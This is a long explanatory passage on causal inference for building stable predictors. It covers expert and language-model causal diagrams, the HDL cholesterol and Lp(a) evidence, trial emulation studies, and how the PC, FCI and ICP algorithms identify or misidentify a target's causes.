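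The typical diagram had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables form 66 pairs, so 37 pairs had no arrow. A researcher who leaves out an arrow assumes that neither variable directly affects the other. Tennant and colleagues suspect that researchers omit arrows because they hesitate to assert causation without strong evidence, even though omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one.

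Published diagrams are also a poor source for deciding which features are effects of the target. Deng and Du found a collider, a variable with arrows coming in from two others, in only 4% of the diagrams. A simple example is a variable that both the exposure and the outcome influence. Researchers looking for confounders have little reason to draw the outcome's effects, but someone building a predictor most needs to get that part of the graph right.

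### How far separately drawn diagrams agree

Few studies directly compare diagrams that several experts drew independently. The workshop on online consultations allows a small comparison. For the effect on use of hospital services, the final diagram had 15 confounders. The workshop group and the research team had both named seven of these (47%), including the patient's age, income and health. Six others, such as waiting times and the doctor's clinical experience, came only from the research team. The remaining two, the patient's command of English and digital literacy, came only from the workshop group.

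If both sides were describing the same system, one side or the other is wrong about each of the eight disputed variables, so the two lists contain at least eight mistakes between them. There could be more, because people who learned from the same textbooks can share the same misconception, and any or all of the seven shared variables could be wrong too.

Agreement between experts can be misleading. Suppose two experts each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions, and 94% of the answers they agree on are correct. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every question, but only 80% of those answers are correct. So a panel that always agrees may be less trustworthy, on the points its members agree on, than a panel that often disagrees. It helps to ask experts from different backgrounds and to collect their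 answers before they talk to each other.

Lin and colleagues asked 20 people about pairs of variables in Asia, a textbook network about lung disease with eight variables and eight arrows. Some participants were almost uniformly confident in their answers, while others' confidence varied from question to question. Agreement between participants also varied by question, from broad consensus to a wide spread of answers. Lin and colleagues suggest detecting false beliefs by their inconsistency, for instance by repeating a question or rephrasing it in terms of an intervention. This should catch guessing but miss misconceptions that people hold consistently.

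Experts' causal judgments can also differ from what an algorithm infers from data. In *An Experiment in Causal Discovery Using a Pneumonia Database*, Spirtes and Cooper compared physicians' opinions about what causes what with the output of a causal discovery algorithm and found the two statistically independent. The physicians and the algorithm can't both have been accurate, but the comparison alone doesn't show which was wrong.

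### Asking for an order instead of arrows

Some apparent errors come from the question rather than the expert. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Order*, point out that someone who is asked whether one variable causes another will rightly say yes when the effect is only indirect. They prove that even a perfect expert, asked about one pair at a time, produces a graph with

$$\sum_i \left(|\text{de}(X_i)| - |\text{ch}(X_i)|\right)$$

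surplus arrows, where $\text{de}(X_i)$ is the set of variables that $X_i$ affects directly or indirectly and $\text{ch}(X_i)$ the set it affects directly. In other words, every indirect effect becomes an extra arrow.

The perfect expert always gets the causal order right, which is a sequence in which every variable comes before everything it influences. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore suggest asking experts for an order. They also propose asking about three variables at a time and ruling out loops among them. Each pair of variables appears in several of these triples, and a majority vote across them decides the answer for that pair.

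They tried both kinds of question on 15 people with undergraduate training in science or engineering but none in causality. The table gives the average number of missing, extra and reversed arrows.

| Graph | Pairs of variables | Mistakes when asked about pairs | Mistakes when asked about triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 10 | 4.67 | 1.67 |
| Cancer | 10 | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| Survey | 15 | 6.33 | 3.67 |
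| Asia (modified) | 21 | 11.67 | 11.33 |

The triplet figures somewhat overstate accuracy, because the researchers settled tied votes by looking up the true graph. In the Cancer graph, pollution and smoking cause cancer, which causes shortness of breath and a positive X-ray. When asked about pairs, the annotators scored worse on this graph than an empty graph would have, which would miss only the four true arrows. But even a perfect expert would be scored as adding four surplus arrows, because pollution and smoking each affect both symptoms indirectly. The form of the question could therefore explain nearly all of the annotators' mistakes, and the order they implied was correct.

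A correct causal order is almost enough to build a stable predictor. The variables that come before the target include all of its measured parents and none of its effects. The rest are indirect causes or irrelevant. If no parent is missing and there is no hidden confounder, they add no information about the target once the parents are in the model, so predicting from everything earlier in the order is as stable as predicting from the parents alone, though it requires estimating more weights. A correct order doesn't help with missing causes, however.

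### The Coronary Drug Project as a test of diagrams

Scoring a diagram requires a known answer, which real data seldom provide. The Coronary Drug Project is an exception. Between 1966 and 1969, this trial enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. A 1980 analysis found that men who took their placebo regularly were more likely to survive than men who did not. A placebo should have no effect on mortality, so the survival gap presumably reflects other differences between the groups. Statistical adjustment at the time could not remove the gap, and some researchers concluded that no analysis could correct for the differences between people who take their pills and people who don't.

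*Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) describes how later methods changed that conclusion. The original analysis adjusted for patients' characteristics at the start of the trial, but a man whose health worsens over the next five years may stop taking his pills. In 2016, Murray and Hernán also adjusted for health measured at later visits. They gave more weight to men whose pill-taking was unusual for someone with their history, so that pill-taking was no longer related to measured health in the weighted data. With this and other improvements, the gap in five-year survival shrank from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5.

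Their 2018 analysis of the 2,787 men on placebo also took the timing of deaths into account, and its main estimate was 0.01 points (95% confidence interval −12.2 to 13.2). The unadjusted gap was 9.6 points, and its interval also included zero (−7.0 to 28.9). A diagram can therefore pass a test that only requires the interval to include zero, even if the adjustment it implies removes no confounding. The estimate's distance from zero is more informative, but with intervals this wide it is also partly due to chance.

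Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation*, used the trial to compare ways of choosing a diagram's variables and arrows. They drew a diagram by each method, derived the smallest sufficient set of adjustment variables from it, and applied that set to the data. When they adjusted only for characteristics at the start of the trial, every diagram gave a similar, biased estimate. The estimates differed once they also adjusted for changes over time. The best result came from the diagram that began with a list of everything that might predict death, rather than pill-taking. In general, they recommend starting with predictors of the outcome rather than predictors of the exposure. This also suits people building predictors, who need to know what influences the outcome and have no exposure to consider.

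Gururaghavendran and Murray (2025), in *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference?*, asked whether novices could get equally good results from causal discovery software. They ran four common algorithms on 39 characteristics from the start of the trial, plus pill-taking and death. They varied the statistical thresholds and how much information about time order they gave the software, from none to a ranking with age and race first and death last. In many runs, they repeated the analysis on 100 resampled datasets. The combined graphs often contained loops, so the researchers could not read the adjustment variables off them. They then kept every characteristic that appeared as a possible cause of death or of pill-taking in at least one resample.

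This gave 15 different adjustment sets. Adjusting only for starting characteristics removed about 36% of the bias, similar to earlier published analyses. Adjusting over time left more bias than using the variables chosen by the trial's original expert team, and only about half of the analyses were compatible with no effect. The generous rule for keeping variables may be part of the problem, because it lets in characteristics that affect pill-taking but not death. Debertin and colleagues found that such variables can make the correction for bias worse. So the comparison is between experts and novices who had to improvise, and Gururaghavendran and Murray advise novices not to use these algorithms without expert help.

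Both studies score estimates of an effect, not predictions, and a diagram can do well at one and badly at the other. Very different graphs can lead to the same adjustment. In the experiments by Vashishtha and colleagues, changing the graph did not change the error in the estimated effect as long as the causal order stayed correct. The trial also gives no chance to make the mistake that harms a predictor most, which is taking an effect of the outcome for a cause, because the outcome is death and no measurement on a patient comes after it. All the data come from one trial, so they don't show how a predictor built on any of these diagrams would perform in another population.

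### Language models as the expert

A language model can answer the same questions as a human expert, at far lower cost. Vashishtha and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. When asked about each of the 190 pairs of variables in Child, a medical graph with 20 variables, GPT-3.5 made 177 mistakes, and its answers formed thousands of loops. GPT-4 made 148 mistakes and formed even more loops. Asking about triplets instead of pairs helped much more than switching to GPT-4. With triplets, GPT-3.5 made only 28 mistakes (GPT-4 settled the tied votes), and just one true arrow ran against the resulting order.

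Child, Cancer and Asia are standard benchmarks that have been on the internet for years, so a model may score well on them by reproducing graphs it saw in training, which would not help with a new set of variables. Vashishtha and colleagues therefore added less familiar graphs about nerve pain, Alzheimer's disease and Covid-19. On the nerve pain graph, triplets reduced GPT-3.5's mistakes from 212 to 24, but they also left 13 of the 22 variables without any arrow. A model that draws few arrows makes few mistakes on a sparse graph, so the drop overstates the improvement. On the other two graphs, triplets did no better on arrows than a pairwise question with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Triplets produced 30 mistakes for Covid-19 and 28 for Alzheimer's disease, compared with 27 and 26 for the pairwise question.

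Unfamiliar graphs solve the problem only temporarily, because later models may be trained on the papers that contain them. Experts also drew these graphs, so a high score measures agreement with experts, which has the limits described above. Lin and colleagues propose using language models as a check when a crowd may share a misconception, but a model trained on the same literature the crowd learned from could easily reproduce it. A more convincing test would use causal relationships established by experiment after the model's training data ended.

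Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer mistakes on such graphs, but it's still safer to use their answers in a way that tolerates errors. One way is to start a discovery algorithm from the model's causal order. On Child with 10,000 rows of data, this reduced the number of true arrows that ran against the order from 2.8 to 1 for one algorithm, but with 250 rows the number rose slightly, from 3 to 3.5. Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues (2026) note in *From Guess2Graph* that existing methods of this kind offer guarantees only if the expert is always right or can state how uncertain each answer is. Their own method uses guesses from a person or a language model only to choose which statistical tests to run first, and the test results determine each arrow.

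## How often expert beliefs about causes survive an experiment

The same false arrow can appear in an expert panel's answers, a language model's output and most published diagrams, so it takes an experiment to find out whether an arrow is real. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a treatment, so a later difference between the groups is either the treatment's effect or luck. The Coronary Drug Project gave a known answer for one arrow, from placebo to survival. Researchers have tested enough other believed causes in trials to give a rough idea of how many are confirmed.

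### Genetic variants as a natural trial

Mendelian randomisation, the method behind the estimates for schooling and diabetes, uses gene variants to test whether a substance in the blood causes a disease. No trial can assign people a cholesterol level from birth, but inheritance comes close. Parents pass on their gene variants at random, so a variant that raises the level of a substance sorts people into a high group and a low group much as a coin toss would. A disease that develops at 60 cannot change which variants a person inherited, so it cannot have caused the difference between the groups.

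Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, give three conditions. The variant has to change the substance, it must have no link to confounders, and it must affect the disease only through that substance. The last condition is hard to meet, because many genes do several things at once. If all three hold, the effect of the substance on the disease is

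$$\beta = \frac{\text{effect of the variant on the disease}}{\text{effect of the variant on the substance}},$$

with effects on the disease measured as changes in its log odds.

### HDL cholesterol

For decades, lists of things that protect against heart disease routinely included HDL cholesterol, often called "good cholesterol". In cohort studies, which follow people without assigning them treatment, people with HDL cholesterol one standard deviation higher had 38% lower odds of a heart attack (odds ratio 0.62).

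Voight and colleagues tested whether HDL cholesterol protects against heart attacks, using a genetic variant that 2.6% of people carry. The variant raises HDL cholesterol by about 0.29 standard deviations and had no detectable link to LDL ("bad") cholesterol, blood pressure, body mass index or several other risk factors. If HDL cholesterol protects people as much as the cohort studies suggest, carriers' odds of a heart attack should be $0.62^{0.29} = 0.87$ times those of other people. Among 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not, the actual ratio was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11).

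The same method did detect an effect of LDL cholesterol. A score built from 13 variants gave an odds ratio of 2.13 per standard deviation, compared with 1.54 in cohort studies. A similar score for HDL cholesterol gave 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26), which rules out the cohort estimate for HDL but not a smaller benefit.

A less careful genetic study could have seemed to confirm the old belief that HDL cholesterol prevents heart attacks. Of 15 variants that raise HDL, six were linked to fewer heart attacks, but all six also changed LDL cholesterol or triglycerides (another blood fat).

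In the AIM-HIGH trial, adding niacin to a statin raised HDL cholesterol without reducing cardiovascular events. *CANHEART*, a commentary on HDL cholesterol as a risk factor, describes similar failures in several large trials of niacin and of CETP inhibitors, which block a protein that moves cholesterol between particles. CETP inhibitors also lower LDL cholesterol, so even a successful trial would not have shown that raising HDL cholesterol was the reason.

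Some researchers still defend a weaker version of the belief. In *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions*, Burgess, Freitag and colleagues (2014) estimated the effects of HDL cholesterol, LDL cholesterol and triglycerides together from 185 genetic variants, and concluded that HDL cholesterol may protect independently of the other two. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* reviews the evidence gene by gene. Variants in three genes contradict the belief, while variants in the CETP gene support it, though these variants, like the drugs, also affect LDL cholesterol, which could explain the benefit.

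Total HDL cholesterol may be the wrong measurement. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* reviews genetic studies in which larger HDL particles were associated with higher risk, while more cholesterol in medium-sized particles was associated with lower risk. If so, the standard blood test is a coarse proxy because it adds harmful and protective components together.

### What would have happened to a predictor that relied on HDL

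Using HDL cholesterol as a cause in a predictor means assuming that a given level carries the same risk however a person came to have it. Suppose a new drug raises everyone's level by one standard deviation and does nothing else. For someone whose risk of a heart attack was 10%, a model with the cohort odds ratio would now predict 6.4%, but the true risk would still be 10% if HDL cholesterol has no effect.

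Everyone's prediction falls together, so the model still ranks people in the same order, and someone who checked only the ranking would miss the failure. If doctors gave the drug mainly to high-risk patients, the ranking would get worse too. Where nobody takes such a drug, HDL cholesterol could remain a useful predictor for years, because it is correlated with things that do cause heart attacks.

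The harm from a wrongly identified cause also depends on which other features the model includes. *Impact of risk factors for major cardiovascular diseases* followed men in Uppsala for up to 40 years, during which 552 had a heart attack. HDL cholesterol predicted heart attacks when analysed by itself, but not significantly once the model included LDL cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and other risk factors. A model with most of the real causes would probably give HDL cholesterol a small weight, so a drug that raised it would do less harm to the model's predictions.

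### Claims that failed in trials

HDL cholesterol is only one case, and people cite it because the belief failed. The statistician Stan Young tried to count how often such claims hold up. In a talk, Young (2007) listed 20 claims from observational studies that researchers later tested in randomised trials, on subjects such as vitamin E, hormone replacement therapy and low-fat diets, and only one held up. In a later count, which NISS (the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences) summarises, Young and Alan Karr found 52 such claims in 12 articles from prominent journals, and none held up.

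Weak trials cannot explain why none of the 52 claims was confirmed. If all of them were true and each trial had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, about 42 would have been confirmed. But many of the trials tested several supplements on the same participants, so the 52 results are not independent. If they were, zero successes would put the true share of claims that survive below about 6% with 95% confidence. Counting each article as one observation raises that limit to 22%.

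The larger problem is selection, because funders pay for big trials when a claim is important and in doubt. Suppose experts hold 100 causal beliefs, of which 90 are true. Funders test half of the false beliefs but only 5% of the true ones, since hardly anyone questions those. They would then test five false beliefs and, on average, 4.5 true ones, so more than half of the tested beliefs would be false, although only 10% of all the beliefs are. Young's counts are therefore a reason to doubt contested claims in nutrition and medicine, but we can't use them to estimate the error rate for a list that includes age and smoking.

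### The same question in observational data and in a trial

RCT-DUPLICATE, a project at Harvard Medical School, chose its questions differently. It picked drug trials that insurance records could imitate well, which makes agreement with the trial results more likely. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes how the team imitated 32 trials using American records. The team selected patients who met each trial's entry criteria, matched patients taking different drugs on more than 100 characteristics, and registered every protocol before analysing the outcomes.

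The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82. It was 0.93 in the 16 cases where the records allowed a close imitation of the trial, and 0.53 in the other 16. The team made this split only afterwards, based on design and measurement rather than on whether the patients were similar in age or sex. A reanalysis, *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, traced much of the disagreement to treatment that began in hospital, existing medication that patients had to stop when they joined the trial, and drugs that took effect slowly.

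*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. The correlation dropped to 0.58, and in 79% of pairs the difference was small enough to be due to chance. For the 62 pairs in which the emulation closely imitated the trial, the figures were 0.83 and 87%. Agreement also seemed worse when the share of women differed by more than 20 percentage points between the emulation and the trial, but the evidence for this is weak (P = 0.07).

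Nearly all of these analysts knew the trial's result beforehand, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, so some may have steered their analyses towards the known result. RCT-DUPLICATE correctly predicted the results of two trials before they came out. But Wang and colleagues also cite a review of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first, and those studies markedly overestimated the benefits.

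Observational studies can agree well with trials on average and still be far off in individual cases. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* covers 29 reviews of drug research, including observational studies that may not have been designed to imitate a trial. The typical difference from the trials was small, but 43.2% of comparisons differed by an amount the paper classes as extreme, and in 17.6% the results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

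In nutrition, Stadelmaier, Beyerbach and colleagues (2024) compare the evidence from trials and cohort studies in *Evaluating agreement between evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, and Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues (2025) compare individual studies of each kind in *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*. A cohort study records what people eat over many years, while a trial often gives them a pill for a few years. The two can therefore disagree without either being wrong, and a feature list has to specify which of the two exposures it includes.

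### From agreement to an error rate

Someone listing causal features needs to know how often a believed cause turns out not to be one, which a correlation or an agreement rate doesn't measure. RCT-DUPLICATE's published estimates allow a rough count. The team got a single pooled result for 30 of its 32 imitations of trials, and in 20 of those the insurance records showed a statistically significant effect. The trials confirmed 11 of these 20 effects, found no significant effect in eight cases, and found the opposite effect in one, a trial of treatment for chronic lung disease.

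Nine of the 20 apparent effects (45%) were not confirmed. That figure overstates the error rate, because in five of the nine cases the two estimates were close enough for chance to explain the difference. In the other four, 20% of all the apparent effects, the estimates clearly conflict.

The records also missed four of the 16 effects that the trials established and showed one in the opposite direction. They showed the other 11. All four misses came from pairs in which the trial was not closely imitated, but clear conflicts were about equally common in both groups (two of 11 and two of nine). Careful design therefore seems to have done more to prevent missed causes than false ones, although these numbers are tiny.

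### A failed trial can involve a real cause

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a cholesterol-carrying particle similar to LDL. Of the 25 genetic variants that Voight and colleagues tested individually, the one that raises Lp(a) was associated with the largest increase in heart attacks. In November 2026, researchers reported the first large trial of a drug that targets Lp(a). According to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), the drug, pelacarsen, lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78% in a trial of more than 8,300 people with cardiovascular disease, but did not change how soon they had a heart attack, stroke or similar event.

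Kausik Ray, a specialist interviewed in Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, still considers Lp(a) a cause. He suggests that the drug may only help people with even higher Lp(a) levels, or people whose other risk factors are uncontrolled, or that treatment may have to start earlier or last longer. Any of these could be right, but similar explanations can be offered after almost any failed trial, so they shouldn't count for much until someone tests them.

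A predictor could fail here even if Ray is right. If the damage builds up over decades, the cause is lifelong exposure, and the current reading is a proxy for it. Treatment cuts the reading by 78% but doesn't change past exposure. A model that uses the current reading would predict a benefit for treated patients that the trial did not find.

### What a successful trial leaves open

A successful trial doesn't show that a cause is also a parent, meaning a direct cause. Enlicitide, a pill that lowers LDL cholesterol by more than half, won approval in July 2026 before anyone had data on whether it prevents heart attacks. Ray expects it to prevent them to an extent that depends on how far LDL cholesterol falls, which would make the pill only an indirect cause.

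Ray is confident because lowering LDL cholesterol through five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular disease. For a predictor, this is better evidence than any single trial because it suggests that risk follows LDL cholesterol however the change is made. HDL cholesterol turned out to lack this invariance.

### What error rate to assume

If only observational studies support a feature's causal role, a 20% chance that it isn't a cause is a reasonable but rough starting estimate. Four conflicts in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 6% to 44%, and that range doesn't account for the choice of trials, which favoured agreement. The evidence also concerns only drugs, whereas feature lists include things like schooling, which researchers can rarely assign at random. If each of 12 such features has an independent 20% chance of not being a cause, there is a 7% chance that all 12 are causes.

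The rate of wrongly identified causes should be much lower for a feature like LDL cholesterol, where cohort studies, genetics and trials agree, and much higher for a single contested association like those Young counted. The rate of missed causes is harder to estimate. RCT-DUPLICATE failed to find five of 16 known effects, but its analysts knew which effects to look for, whereas experts listing causes can also leave out ones that never occur to them. None of these studies measured how often a confirmed cause is also a direct parent, so a list of supposed parents probably contains more mistakes than these rates imply.

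## How discovery algorithms choose causes, and where they go wrong

Causal discovery algorithms infer a causal graph, or part of one, from data, so they go wrong for different reasons than experts do. A made-up example with five variables is enough to show how the main algorithms work. Suppose diet affects weight, weight and inherited risk both affect diabetes, and diabetes damages the eyes:

$$\text{diet} \to \text{weight} \to \text{diabetes} \leftarrow \text{inherited risk}, \qquad \text{diabetes} \to \text{eye damage}.$$

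The target is diabetes, so the right answer is weight and inherited risk. For now, assume that every statistical test gives the correct result.

### PC removes links, then adds directions

Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced the PC algorithm in 1991. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe how it works. PC first decides which variables have a direct link:

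1. It links every pair of variables, which gives ten links here.
2. It removes the link between any two variables that are independent. Inherited risk loses its links to diet and weight.
3. It holds one variable fixed and tests the remaining pairs again. Among people of the same weight, diet is unrelated to diabetes and to eye damage. Among people with the same diabetes status, weight and inherited risk are unrelated to eye damage. Four more links go.
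4. It holds two or more variables fixed, and stops when no more links can go. The four links that remain are the real ones.

PC then works out the direction of each link. Weight and inherited risk are both linked to diabetes but are independent of each other. If diabetes affected either of them, they would be correlated, so both arrows must point into diabetes. Weight and eye damage are also both linked to diabetes, but they became independent only when PC held diabetes fixed, so their arrows can't both point into diabetes. Since the arrow from weight does, the other must point from diabetes to eye damage. PC therefore correctly identifies weight and inherited risk as the parents of diabetes, and eye damage as an effect.

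PC leaves the link between diet and weight undirected, because the data would have the same independences if weight affected diet. The result is an equivalence class of two graphs, both of which give diabetes the same parents. But if nobody had recorded inherited risk, PC could not direct any of the links, and four graphs would fit the data equally well. Weight is the only parent of diabetes in two of them, eye damage is the only parent in the third, and diabetes has no parents in the fourth. More rows of data wouldn't help, but knowing that the eye damage came after the diabetes would.

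PC assumes faithfulness, no hidden confounders and correct test results. It also assumes that each variable is independent of everything it doesn't influence, given its parents. Averin and colleagues consider correct test results the most fragile of these assumptions in practice.

### FCI allows for hidden confounders

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) starts like PC. It then runs further tests that hold more distant variables fixed, because a hidden confounder can create false links that PC's tests cannot remove. FCI marks each end of a link with an arrowhead, a tail or a circle. A circle means that the data do not determine whether the end is an arrowhead or a tail.

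In the example, FCI puts arrowheads at the diabetes end of the links from weight and inherited risk, and circles at the other end. This means diabetes causes neither of them, but each could either cause diabetes or just share a hidden confounder with it. FCI therefore confirms no parents of diabetes, while PC names two. FCI does confirm that diabetes causes eye damage, so it still excludes eye damage from the parents. If the data included a second, independent cause of weight, such as exercise, FCI could also confirm that weight causes diabetes.

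PC assumes that there are no hidden confounders, and it can fail badly when there are. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) describes four measured variables arranged in a ring, where each neighbouring pair shares a hidden cause and none of the four affects any other. With perfect independence tests, FCI gets this right, but PC's rules give every link two conflicting directions. Some software resolves these conflicts without warning, for instance by letting a later decision overwrite an earlier one, so the user sees a graph with no sign of conflict in which every arrow is false.

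### Score-based search

Score-based search compares whole graphs instead of testing one link at a time. A typical score measures how well each variable's parents predict it, minus a penalty for every arrow, since extra arrows almost always improve the fit a little. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs without loops, few enough for a computer to score them all. With more variables, an algorithm such as GES (greedy equivalence search) makes one small change at a time until the score stops improving, while NOTEARS turns the search into a continuous optimisation problem. The usual scores are equal for all graphs in an equivalence class, so in the diabetes example score-based search would give the same answer as PC. Faltenbacher and colleagues cite recent evidence that score-based methods do better than PC on simulated data, particularly when the relationships are linear, but they expect methods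 based on PC to handle hidden confounders more easily.

### ICP keeps what every stable set has in common

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests sets of features for invariance instead of drawing a graph, and keeps only the features common to all the sets it accepts. In the diabetes example, with regions as the domains, it tests each of the 16 possible sets of the four features. In the faster of the two tests that Peters and colleagues propose, ICP fits one regression per set to the data from all regions and rejects the set if the mean or variance of the prediction errors differs between regions.

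If $\hat{S}$ is the returned list, $S^*$ the true parents and $\alpha$ the chosen error level, then under ICP's assumptions

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, this is the guarantee from earlier. It holds because the set of true parents is invariant, and ICP's test wrongly rejects any given invariant set at most 5% of the time. Whenever ICP accepts the set of true parents, every feature common to all accepted sets must be a true parent. Only this one test has to be correct, so the guarantee holds however many sets ICP tries.

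The drawback, again, is that ICP can miss parents. If the regions differ only in diet, then diet alone and weight alone are both invariant sets, so ICP returns an empty list. According to the exact rule in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, ICP with perfect tests finds a parent only if the differences between domains act directly on that parent, or on another cause of the target that the parent influences. With a single domain there are no differences, so the list is always empty.

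If the tests are perfect, adding domains never shortens the list of identified causes and may lengthen it. Merging domains gives each test more data but can shorten the list. Someone with a single dataset can also split it by a variable the target cannot influence, such as year of birth. The guarantee still holds, but the resulting domains may not differ enough for the method to find any parents.

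### Variants that recover more parents

Invariant ancestry search combines all the minimal invariant sets, meaning those that stop being invariant if they lose any feature. Its list can therefore include indirect causes. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (Nguyen and Sabuncu, 2024) proposes MMSE-ICP, which picks the minimal invariant set that predicts the target best. The method relies on the fact that no set of features that excludes the target's effects can predict the target better than the full set of its direct causes. The table shows what each method returns for diabetes when all tests are correct.

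| What the regions affect directly | ICP | Invariant ancestry search | MMSE-ICP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight and inherited risk | Weight, inherited risk | Weight, inherited risk | Weight, inherited risk |
| Weight only | Weight | Weight | Weight |
| Diet only | Nothing | Diet, weight | Weight |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

None of the methods finds inherited risk unless it differs between the regions in the data, so a predictor built on the causes they find could fail in a new region where inherited risk is different. Nguyen and Sabuncu prove that, with correct tests, MMSE-ICP finds every parent if the differences between domains affect all of them, directly or through other variables. A change to one variable far upstream can be enough, whereas ICP may need changes to every variable in the data.

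Both variants lose part of ICP's protection. If ICP's tests are too weak to reject any set, it returns an empty list. Invariant ancestry search, however, needs tests strong enough to reject the sets that are not invariant. If a weak test accepts eye damage alone as an invariant set, eye damage goes on the list. MMSE-ICP can make the same mistake, especially if eye damage predicts diabetes well. MMSE-ICP also assumes no hidden confounders and additive random noise in each variable.

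Testing every set of features soon becomes impractical, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. Nguyen and Sabuncu propose fastICP, which starts with all features, removes some until the rest are invariant, and then prunes the list one feature at a time. It runs far fewer tests, but it relies on a rule of thumb to decide what to remove first.

### How one wrong test makes an effect look like a parent

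Real tests make mistakes, and a single one can reverse an arrow at the target. Faltenbacher and colleagues describe a chain of three variables in which each link has a coefficient of 0.2 and all the noise has variance 1. Suppose the chain runs from weight through diabetes to eye damage, with all three measured on continuous scales. PC can then go wrong as follows:

1. Weight and eye damage have a correlation of only 0.039. The test finds nothing significant, so PC wrongly removes their link.
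2. Diabetes has a correlation of about 0.2 with each of the others, so PC keeps both of those links.
3. PC never checks what happens to weight and eye damage when it holds diabetes fixed, because their link is already gone.
4. Weight and eye damage now look like two independent variables that both have a link to diabetes, so PC points both arrows into diabetes.

PC now wrongly identifies eye damage as a parent. If the first test had been correct, PC would have left both directions open.

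Faltenbacher and colleagues say that this happens in most simulations even with 10,000 rows of data. That seems too high for a standard test at the 5% level, which misses a correlation of 0.039 about 76% of the time with 1,000 rows but only 2.5% of the time with 10,000.

Extra variables can reveal the error. Suppose the data also include inherited risk, and PC correctly finds that it is independent of eye damage only when diabetes is held fixed. This rules out an arrow from eye damage into diabetes, so PC's decisions contradict each other. Variants of PC that run additional tests can also detect the error in the three-variable case.

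PC can get the target's causes wrong because of an error in a test that doesn't involve the target. Suppose the target is diabetes, and the dataset also records eye damage, falls and missed work. Diabetes causes eye damage, which causes the other two. If PC wrongly finds that falls and missed work are independent, it draws an arrow from each of them to eye damage. Its rules then require the remaining arrow to run from eye damage to diabetes. Eye damage now appears as a cause of diabetes instead of an effect, even though every test involving diabetes was correct. Faltenbacher and colleagues give a larger example in which an error about three variables could make a whole chain of arrows point the wrong way.

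They also propose detecting some of these errors by counting how many of the test results agree with the final graph. In simulations with 10,400 random graphs of four to nine variables, final graphs with lower agreement had more mistakes on average. In the ring with hidden causes, agreement stayed near 85% as the data grew from 100 rows to 10,000, which suggests a broken assumption rather than too little data. But perfect agreement does not show that the graph is right, since all the tests that PC ran in the three-variable chain agree with the wrong graph.

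### Dependences too weak to detect

The faithfulness assumption rules out effects that cancel exactly. Suppose X directly raises Y by 2 units but also raises Z by 1 unit, which lowers Y by 2. X and Z are both parents of Y, but X and Y are independent in the data. PC therefore removes the link between X and Y and concludes that both affect Z, so it returns no parents for Y. Faltenbacher and colleagues use this example to show that a violation of faithfulness can be undetectable from PC's test results.

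Exact cancellation should be rare, but partial cancellation or a weak effect causes the same trouble in a limited sample. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (*Since Faithfulness Fails*, 2025) estimated how often this happens in randomly generated networks with non-linear relationships. In sparse six-variable networks, the weakest real dependence exceeded a correlation of 0.03 only about half the time, and 0.1 only about 20% of the time. A standard test needs about 8,700 rows to detect a correlation of 0.03 four times out of five. The problem got worse in larger and denser networks.

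They then tested a score-based method under very favorable conditions. They generated 90 datasets from small neural networks, with five variables each, no hidden confounders and the right kind of noise. The method used the same kind of network that had generated the data, trained a separate one for each variable with each possible set of parents, and scored every possible graph. Its mistakes therefore could not be explained by a poor model or an incomplete search.

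With 250 rows, the method found the right equivalence class for 26 of the 90 datasets. It found 34 with 2,500 rows and only 35 with 8,000. Almost a quarter of the links in the average result were still wrong. Datasets that needed all 8,000 rows always had a very weak dependence somewhere, below 0.05 on the researchers' measure. Of ten datasets examined more closely, one had 11 wrong graphs that scored significantly better than the true graph even with 8,000 rows.

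Olko and colleagues also tested four published neural methods on networks of ten variables. The methods made more errors when the weakest dependence was weaker (rank correlation −0.46), and more data did not consistently improve their results. Olko and colleagues conclude that the field needs a different approach rather than better neural networks.

That conclusion may be too strong for someone who only wants one target's parents, because a graph counts as wrong if any link is wrong, even one far from the target. Randomly generated networks may also contain more weak effects than real systems do, although Olko and colleagues think large real systems are unlikely to avoid the problem.

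### Targets with many parents

A target with many parents is harder for PC, because separating the target from an indirect cause can require holding all its parents fixed at once. Averin and colleagues explain that tests lose power as the number of fixed variables grows. The loss is worst for categorical data. Fixing ten yes-or-no variables divides the data into 1,024 groups, so 1,000 rows average less than one per group. The number of tests can also grow exponentially with the number of links per variable.

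Analysts therefore often limit how many variables PC may hold fixed at once. If diabetes had six parents and the limit were four, PC might never separate diabetes from diet, leaving a false link between them. Weak tests cause the opposite error by removing real links.

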